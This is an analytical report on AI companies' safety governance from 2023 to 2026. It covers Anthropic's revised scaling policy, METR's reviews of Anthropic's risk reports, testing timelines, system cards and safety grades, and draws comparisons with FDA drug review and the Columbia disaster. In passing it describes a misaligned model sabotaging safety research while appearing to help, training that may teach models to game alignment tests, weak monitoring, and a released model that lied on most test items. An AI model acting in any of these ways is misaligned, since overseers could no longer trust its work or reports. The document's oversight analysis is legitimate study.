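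### Who can delay a release

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic also promised to appoint a responsible scaling officer to oversee the policy.

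Under the version adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and this officer jointly decided whether to release a model that might have crossed a threshold. Before going ahead, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the directors. The recognised authority to delay a release therefore belonged to these two executives, and a tester could only try to persuade them. But anyone who could show that the safeguards fell short could cite the written rule and argue that the company had already promised to stop.

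Anthropic removed that promise on 24 February 2026. Announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it was reinforcing what had worked and making its decisions more transparent. Firstpost relays a blunter explanation that the company gave Business Insider, which cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes this passage and adds that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic once hoped for.

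Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the promise with recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and rules for outside review of those reports. An appendix contains commitments that relate to competitors. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. His view has some merit, because nobody in 2023 knew what a dangerous model would look like in 2026, and a company that commits to the wrong test may spend its effort on passing it. Amodei also defends the revision as necessary for flexibility.

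Critics say Anthropic broke a promise when it dropped its commitment to pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats this as a question of trust, and points out that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made the commitments. Anthropic could have written in 2023 that it would pause only if its competitors did the same, but it didn't, and some people probably joined or supported the company because of what it did write. A promise to pause is also most useful when competition is fierce, because that is when executives are most tempted to carry on. Heightened competition therefore doesn't show that users no longer needed the promise, though it is a good explanation for why Anthropic dropped it.

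In practice, this leaves more to the judgement of senior managers. The post of responsible scaling officer still exists and is now held by Sam McCandlish, a cofounder. The trust may ask for an outside review of a risk report, but it had not done so for the August report when Mowshowitz wrote about it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A safety researcher who wants to stop a model must now show both that the safeguards are inadequate and that stopping is wise given what competitors are doing. That case is much harder to make, because executives know more about competitors than researchers do.

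### METR's review of misalignment risk

The risk reports are supposed to make up for some of this lost certainty by letting outsiders check the company's reasoning. METR, the nonprofit evaluator that also investigated OpenAI's July incident, has reviewed them several times. Each time, it broadly accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk but criticised the case supporting that conclusion.

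In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the argument relied on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". With only the report to go on, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because other evidence, including its own tests, showed that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the research in question.

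Anthropic's next report, in August, was 186 pages long and raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A misaligned model might, for instance, sabotage safety research while appearing to help with it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk in July, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

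The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not examine models or interview staff. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

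### METR's estimate of the pace of research

METR's next project, which was much larger, studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. Amodei had promised in September to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and the METR staff saw test scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, staffing and AI use. They also held about 15 interviews. They took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

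Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measure, a composite score from many benchmarks, had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate. The uncertainty is large.

| METR's choice of analysis | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
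| Other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Figures that would not have surprised the team | 1.3 or 3 times |

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Another said that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

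Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a good reason for safety as well as commercially, since details of how to speed up research would help every laboratory that read them. But McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to verify, and they leave readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words.

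The wording of Anthropic's public risk report was much more reassuring than that of the private one. In the public version, Brinsa recounts, the company described the speed-up from AI as considerable but less than a doubling. In the private version, it added that the speed-up might plausibly have passed that point. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, too close to 2 for anyone to measure the difference. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November the company said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

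Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR is a real check, arguing that it has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies' employees, and has no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw. METR's reviews are not deferential, since they often call the company's evidence inadequate. The objection about authority is stronger, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot delay a model, and it saw only what the company agreed to show. Even so, Anthropic let its researchers explain unreleased results to METR in the same autumn that OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute partly over contact with METR.

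### Can review keep up?

METR considers the risk low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, but it also found that those capabilities are improving about twice as fast as before. These findings are more worrying together than separately, because each new model weakens the best argument that it is safe. Anthropic will have to rely more on safeguards and alignment training, which METR found less convincing.

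Outside reviews also go out of date sooner. METR's November review covers models dated 15 July. The table shows how much progress, measured at the older pace, Anthropic would have made between that date and each publication, assuming its pace has doubled.

| Publication in 2026 | Days after 15 July | Equivalent days at the older pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report (14 August) | 30 | 60 |
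| METR on misalignment (20 October) | 97 | 194 |
| METR on automated research (5 November) | 113 | 226 |

By the time METR published its view of the July models in November, Anthropic's research had made progress that would once have taken more than seven months. That estimate would be 147 days if research were moving at 1.3 times the older pace, and 339 days at three times. A late review can still expose bad reasoning that the company would otherwise repeat, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to train or release the next model.

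Anthropic could respond to this by making safety work faster too. AI already helps with parts of it. Models can write tests, attack other models with thousands of hostile prompts, and read logs that no person has time for. The August risk report has a section for Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment. Such a review may catch errors with little effort, but having a model check an argument that models like it are safe is an obvious conflict of interest.

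Whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research depends on how much of each it can do. If AI does part of a project ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the project as a whole speeds up more when that part is larger. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has modelled how faster coding at Anthropic turns into faster research. He notes that if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, the gain is limited however fast coding becomes. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

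| Share of the project that AI speeds up (invented figures) | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 70% | 2.7 times |

If AI can speed up 70% of capability research but only 50% of safety research, both fields accelerate and safety still falls further behind. Capability research seems more likely to get the larger boost because its results are often easier to score. A researcher who wants a model to write better code can have it try many ideas and keep whichever scores highest, but safety researchers often lack such a score. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or taught them to game the tests.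 Faster experiments do not help much with that problem, and might produce many reassuring results that are weak evidence of safety.

Some safety work, such as testing whether a filter blocks questions about nerve agents or finding a misconfigured test environment, is better suited to automation because it has fairly clear answers. If AI handled more of this work, people could spend their time on harder questions. But the gain is small if they then have to review twice as many models, as the example of review load at the start showed. Employees' sense of their own speed is not a very good guide to progress either. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR estimated that the models were improving at only about twice the old pace. Safety researchers may also feel much faster without getting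 much closer to an answer.

### Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger and Joe Benton

People who have worked at Anthropic disagree about whether to keep working under these conditions. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining (the long first stage of building a model), announced on X that he was leaving the company and the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of racing towards AI that improves itself. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

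Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the safety work was inadequate given the pressure, though he did not call it fake. Coxon said that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause. Coxon was well placed to judge how hard the company was pushing to improve its models, but less so to judge the quality of its safety teams, since he did not work in one.

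Hubinger, who does, replied that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. But he also thought the company was trying its best, and judged the current models to be low-risk (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). Risk can be low now and high within ten years if the models improve faster than the methods for controlling them. Hubinger agrees with METR about today's models and with Coxon about where the industry is going. He differs from Coxon mainly in thinking it is better to stay.

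Joe Benton, whom Hubinger had managed, chose a third course and left to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he explains that he made the move because competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety, and that nobody outside these companies can see how fast the models are advancing. He thinks merely holding progress at its current pace could be a win. His move gives METR someone who knows Anthropic's safety work from the inside, but also adds to the close ties that Gyges complains about.

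Hubinger's reply is also evidence about Anthropic's culture. While the company was preparing to sell shares, Hubinger, a senior researcher there, said publicly that it had no plan for its most important problem. Staff who can say this publicly can probably also say it in meetings, but that does not mean managers will slow down when they hear it.

### The November delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company will now wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop later ones. As part of the same effort, 100 technical staff moved to safety work.

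This is the best evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up some speed for safety. It also adds time for review, which new posts alone do not. The waiting period is especially sensible because it sets a minimum that does not shrink as research gets faster. But two weeks is not long, and a more capable model may need more testing.

The delay may have harmed the company less than it appears. Smaller research projects continued, so the January model can benefit from whatever staff learn in the meantime. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, while it faced mounting criticism from safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. If investors reward a short delay, it is easier for executives to order one.

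Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause nine months before this delay, so no public rule required the delay or determines when it should end. Amodei still rejects a general halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but he wants governments to block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic once promised to do roughly the same thing alone, and a law would remove its main objection by binding competitors too. Until such a law exists, the length of any delay depends on how long Amodei and his colleagues think the company can wait. They could make this delay easier to judge by publishing in January what they fixed and which problems remained.

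## Measurements and interviews across companies

Some evidence about safety work covers several companies. It includes the time testers had with each model, the documents that came with it, grades from outside experts, counts of research papers, and interviews. This evidence depends less on any single dispute, although the companies still supply most of the raw information.

### How long testers had

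In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, and the short deadlines applied to both OpenAI's staff and outside groups. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4, released in March 2023, but sometimes less than a week for newer models. Many outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on the same eight people.

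OpenAI replied that its testing had become more efficient. This is believable for existing tests, since software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight and staff can reuse the questions on its successor. It is less believable for open-ended exploration, because an expert looking for dangers nobody has thought of probably needs about as long as before.

Dates in system cards and testers' reports can be used to check the eight sources. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the dates that developers and outside testers have disclosed. An AI model compiled the list, and miclchen spot-checked it. The list has gaps because developers often don't disclose how long testing lasted. It is most useful where the same tester worked with the same developer several times, as METR did with OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI)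 did with Anthropic.

| Tester and developer | Model | Release | Time for tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, OpenAI | o1-preview | September 2024 | 6 days |
| METR, OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days |
| METR, OpenAI | o3 | April 2025 | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| METR, OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 2025 | Three weeks |
| METR, OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Two weeks |
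| UK AISI, Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Less than a week |
| UK AISI, Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 8 days |
| UK AISI, Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 working days |

METR had about a week with OpenAI's models in the months before the Financial Times article, which fits what the eight people said. It then had two or three weeks with each of the next three models in the table, so testing time did not keep shrinking. The article probably did not cause the improvement, because the longer test of o3 had already started when the article came out.

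Even the longer periods are short by the standard of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of severe risks. Only METR's evaluation of GPT-5 might have met this standard, since METR first received a version of the model four weeks before release.

Short deadlines have affected the outcome of at least one evaluation. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, ahead of a launch on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to design, and it gave no formal assessment.

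These figures also depend on what counts as testing. Outside testers worked with successive versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch, yet OpenAI's staff reportedly had nine days for testing. Both could be true if the nine days were for a near-final version. Early versions give testers time to learn what to look for, but late training can change a model's behaviour.

In July 2026 some outside testers said they were getting days instead of weeks to test models, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). They often had to share one connection to the model and quickly reached its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, pointed out that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". Testers may therefore be slow to complain publicly, so public complaints probably understate the problem.

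A shorter wait before release might also mean that companies are testing earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, argues that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, long before release. If developers act on this argument, the last round of tests could shrink while the total amount of testing grows. METR did not test GPT-5.5 directly in April 2026, partly because it lacked the capacity and partly because it had begun a longer-term assessment of OpenAI, which would not show up in a count of days before launch.

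### How often companies release models

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses an archive of benchmark scores as a stand-in for release dates. It covers eight developers and 24 benchmarks between 2023 and 2026 and measures the months between a developer's successive advances. The median gap was about 2.6 months for OpenAI and 2.9 for Anthropic, the two fastest developers. Each median covers the whole period, so these figures don't show whether releases sped up.

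Release dates show that AI companies have been releasing models faster. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4. Between August 2025 and April 2026, it released six models in under nine months: GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve days apart in February 2026, according to the newsletter AI Central.

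A raw count of models exaggerates the change, because the step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 was much smaller than the step to GPT-4. But if outside testers had two weeks with each of the six models, they would have 12 weeks in total, less than half of the six months that testers reportedly had for GPT-4 alone. Smaller steps may justify less testing for each model, but it is harder to see why they would justify less testing overall when the models can do far more damage.

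### Late and missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March 2025 without information about safety tests, according to a timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to AI development, but *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) also reports that the model card came three weeks late and was only six pages long. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the card "meager". Google published a longer report in late June. Sixty British lawmakers signed a letter accusing the company of breaking the commitments it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google said the model had undergone rigorous checks, including by UK AISI, and that it was meeting its commitments.

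The late card matters because nobody outside the company could check the model's safety or the quality of the tests while the public was already using the model. The model may well have been safe, and the tests may have been good.

| Release | What was missing | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Card for three weeks | The release was experimental |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Safety report | It was not a frontier model |
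| Grok 4, July 2025 | Card for over a month | An adviser said xAI had tested it |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | Card of its own | Probably that it used a model already tested |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think update, February 2026 | New card at release | Existing evaluations applied |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | Card of its own | Probably that it used a model already tested |

The later gaps mostly concern enhanced versions of models that already had cards. Mahajan and a colleague (2026) noted in *the current sota model was released without safety evals* that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 covered the Thinking version but not the more capable Pro. They later corrected their post, because Pro is probably the same model with extra software that runs several attempts and picks the best. OpenAI had said that tests of the underlying model were a good proxy for an earlier Pro version. Miles Brundage had objected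 to a similar omission for o3-pro because a system card is supposed to cover the whole system. His objection is reasonable, since extra attempts can turn an occasional success at a dangerous task into a regular one. OpenAI accepted part of this argument for GPT-5 and ran separate biology tests on the Pro version.

Google's case is more troubling. Gallagher describes it in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a group that monitors companies' safety policies. The updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google said the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that it had run further tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this new model,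 but Google has not confirmed it.

Documentation of the main models has probably improved since early 2025. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) on the day it released the model. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes a 244-page card that Anthropic published in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was not releasing to the public. By contrast, Meta's 2025 card for Llama 4 had about three pages on safety and frontier risks, according to Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Length is a crude measure, but three pages leave little room to describe test methods.

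*Silent Updates* (2026) found a similar pattern in a wider sample of nine providers. Seven publish numerical safety results, and six compare the results across versions. However, some providers let customers use a permanent name that always points to the newest model, so a customer may be using a different model from the one described in the card without having changed anything.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), by contrast, says that frontier laboratories are disclosing less. The two findings are compatible, because companies can publish more test results while saying less about other things, such as how they built the model.

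Fuller cards also let outsiders catch companies breaking their own rules. xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of a model that lied at least half the time on a particular test. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, a week later and said the limit did not apply to a coding model. Nobody could have made that criticism if xAI had not published the score, so a company that publishes more may look worse than one that publishes nothing.

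### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, publishes the best-known comparison of AI companies' safety practices. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Seven experts then gave the companies letter grades in the areas they knew best. The institute converted the grades to numbers, averaged them within each area, and averaged the six area scores to get each company's overall score.

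| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Latest score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |

The other four companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, all scored below 0.9. OpenAI's decline may be tiny, because it missed the 2.3 needed for a C+ by 0.02. xAI's drop is larger, but its grade could have fallen even if its safety staff and tests had stayed the same. It had just been through the scandal over sexualised images, and the institute had added an indicator for major incidents. For the first time, xAI also did not return the questionnaire. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

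Meta's grade rose in the months when the company was moving and laying off thousands of engineers. The institute credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework. This is a real improvement, but the Index mostly measures what companies publish, which the graders cannot independently verify. The institute admits that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor practice.

The Index is also a crude tool for studying reorganisations. Three of its four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and none covers whom the safety staff report to. If a reorganisation lowered OpenAI's governance grade from C to F, the company's governance score would fall by about 2 points, but its overall score would fall by only a third of a point, or roughly one step on the scale.

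The written recommendations are more informative than the grades about who has authority. The institute urged OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group. It could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. So it can be unclear who has the authority to block a release even at companies that have not recently dissolved a team.

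### Counting safety papers

Researchers have also tried to measure safety work by counting papers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found 80 technical safety papers from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. It included papers on the companies' websites and papers whose first author worked for one of them.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted generative AI papers published from January 2020 to March 2025 by a wider group of companies and universities. About 20% of the companies' 1,272 papers were on safety and reliability, compared with 14% of the universities' 3,140. Excluding Meta, DeepMind had the largest decline in generative AI papers, but the decline was across all subjects, so it does not show that DeepMind's safety research shrank.

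A company may publish fewer safety papers because its staff are doing less research, because the research is going badly, or because managers are holding results back. Competition gives managers a reason to hold results back, since a method for controlling a model may also help a rival build a better one. Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 partly because the limits on publishing had become too much for him, but a count of published papers would not have revealed those limits.

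Companies also publish research in forms other than papers. In December 2025 OpenAI started a blog for alignment research, including work in progress. The 2024 study counted only papers, so a team that switched from papers to blog posts would appear to have stopped doing research.

There are too few papers to detect much in any case. Eighty papers in 31 months is about five per company every six months. Even if a company's average stayed at five, it would publish two or fewer in roughly one half-year out of eight by chance. A researcher who saw the count fall from five to two after a reorganisation could easily mistake chance for an effect of the new structure. Papers also take months to write, so a team's work can keep appearing for a while after the team has gone, as OpenAI's did in June 2024.

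### Estimates of safety staff

Companies seldom say how many safety staff they have, though this should be easier to count. In spring 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked each company roughly how many technical staff its safety research teams had. Z.ai answered "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or subjects but gave no numbers. The other figures come from news reports and cover different kinds of staff.

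| Company | Group | Number |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Superalignment, May 2024 | About 25 |
| xAI | AI safety team, most of 2025 | 2 or 3 |
| Z.ai | Technical safety staff, spring 2026 | At least 10 |
| Google | AI responsibility team, August 2026 | About 90 |
| Anthropic | Technical staff moved to safety and security, November 2026 | More than 100 |

These figures count different groups of people, so they are not a sound basis for ranking the companies. Google's 90 excludes its alignment researchers, Anthropic's 100 covers only the people who moved, and xAI's figure leaves out staff at X who also worked on safety. Still, by any plausible count, xAI had fewer safety staff in 2025 than OpenAI or Google.

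### What interviews add

Unlike these measures, the interviews by Ali and colleagues explain how a reorganisation would harm safety work, although their passage on reorganisations is short. The lead author interviewed 25 people for 30 to 70 minutes each, and the team spent about 40 hours at talks and other events. Several interviewees raised frequent reorganisations without being asked specifically about them. The most detailed account came from the intern who had three bosses in three months. He thought managers were treating the company's structure like a website, constantly making small changes to see what improved the numbers.

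The interviewees could not order changes, so they needed a manager who would argue for them. When a reorganisation moves that manager, the successor has made them no promises. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly had this problem on a larger scale after Ilya Sutskever lost his influence.

Relationships with product teams take work too. One man who worked in trust and safety would find out which member of a team had the most influence, then make sure that person attended when he presented his results. A woman at another company had to judge how often she could ask engineers for help before they got annoyed. Both relied on knowledge of particular people, which loses its value when those people move.

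The intern also risked repeating projects that earlier staff had tried. Suppose a reviewer needs three months after each reorganisation to find the right people and learn what has already failed. She would spend an eighth of her time on this if the company reorganised every two years, and half if it reorganised every six months.

This mechanism is plausible, but the study cannot show how large the effect is. An intern would have known little about a company's past projects even with the same boss throughout. The researchers did not compare reorganised teams with teams that had not been reorganised, and people whose new manager was an improvement may have had no reason to mention it. The interviewees worked at companies with roughly 6,000 employees or more, while OpenAI had about 1,700 in 2024. In a smaller company it may be easier to find the right person again.

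Journalists conducted most of the more recent interviews, including those with the Financial Times' eight sources and the testers who spoke to Axios. These sources are better placed than Ali and colleagues' interviewees to describe frontier models, but the journalists did not choose them to be representative. Meta's internal survey has the advantage of being repeated at the same company, but it measured how employees felt about working there, not how well they tested products.

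### Whether the data could detect a change

Few of these measures cover the months both before and after a reorganisation. The first METR test in the table above took place four months after OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, so there is no earlier METR figure to compare it with. In any case, that team did research and did not review releases. The next few tests got longer, whereas one would expect shorter tests if losing the team had led to rushed reviews.

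The only testing duration miclchen found for Google is the "number of weeks" that outside testers had with Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024. This was just before Google moved its responsibility staff into DeepMind, and there is no later figure to compare it with. Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, 11 months after the move. The delay fits poorly with Google's claim that the move would make accountability clearer, but a single late card could have many causes.

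The data do not cover OpenAI's July 2026 reorganisation or Google's planned transfer that September, because the list of testing times ends in April 2026 and the evidence for the Index ends in June. xAI and Meta both reorganised between the last two editions of the Index, and their grades moved in opposite directions for reasons that had little to do with their structure. The data therefore do not confirm that reorganisations harm safety work, but they could easily have missed serious harm.

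Better data would not be expensive to collect. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose "two published clocks" for each laboratory, the time it takes to build a system and the time it takes to check it. They also propose counting the decisions that changed after somebody challenged them, which they consider more telling than the number of launches stopped. If laboratories published these figures for several releases before and after a reorganisation, outsiders could see a large change within a year at OpenAI's recent pace of releases.

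A company could make its checking time look better by counting from the first automated scan, so it would also need to publish the hours that people spent. Even repeating an existing question would help. In spring 2026 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that Johannes Heidecke and Mia Glaese led its safety research teams, and it listed Preparedness among their groups and projects. Asking again after July would show how OpenAI now describes that work, and a headcount in both answers would have shown whether fewer people were doing it.

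## Evidence from drug approval, spaceflight, aviation and software

AI companies' records are too short and patchy to show how reorganising for speed affects safety work. Drug approval, spaceflight, aviation and ordinary software have longer records. They also offer more direct evidence about deadlines, reporting lines and frequent releases than nuclear plants, to which David Robinson compared OpenAI. Deadlines and safety staff's lack of independence seem to have done harm in drug approval and spaceflight, but software teams that release more often tend to report fewer failures.

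### Drug-review deadlines

A company must persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it in the United States. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months of an application, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. These averages could exceed the deadline because the FDA can meet it by asking for more data.

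Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008 that drug approvals bunched up in the weeks before a deadline. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times, and counted the problems that emerged once patients were taking them.

| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
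|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinues a dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means that if companies eventually withdrew 2% of the drugs approved at other times, they would withdraw about 10% of those approved just before a deadline. But the interval is so wide that the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 36%.

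The Harvard Gazette (2008) described the finding as about "fast-tracked" drugs, which is a little misleading. A drug approved a week before its deadline has had more review time than one approved three months earlier. The study is therefore weak evidence that short reviews are dangerous, and better evidence that a deadline can make the last part of a review worse. A reviewer with an unanswered question in the last week has to approve the drug, turn it down or miss the deadline.

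Another explanation is that drugs with doubtful data take longer to review. More of them would still be under review as the deadline approached, and they would cause more problems later even if nobody rushed. In 2012, Carpenter, working with different colleagues, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline. Their data from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines interfered with discussion late in the review. This makes the rushing explanation more likely but does not rule out the other.

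FDA staff wrote to the journal that the 2008 study contained errors and that the agency's own records did not support the study's conclusion. The researchers repeated the analysis with corrected data and reported that drugs approved just before deadlines still had more safety problems. Drug withdrawals are rare, so reclassifying two or three drugs can change the estimate greatly. Both sides could argue about the same approval dates, but outsiders seldom know when an AI company's reviewers received a model, let alone when they approved it.

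These figures also leave out the benefit to patients of getting useful drugs sooner. An AI company can make a similar argument for a model that helps doctors or programmers. But it could keep most of that benefit by setting its launch date after the reviewers have finished. KFF Health News notes that no law obliged the FDA to meet its deadlines. An AI company usually chooses its own launch date too.

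### Columbia and the budget for safety

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that the culture and structure of NASA, the US space agency, had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

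The shuttle programme paid for the services of NASA's safety offices, so its budget affected how much checking they could do. The board wrote that the programmes "sustain the very livelihoods of the safety experts" who oversaw them. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters, and was expected to assess his own activities independently. The programme manager was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety but had only one person on the programme's safety staff.

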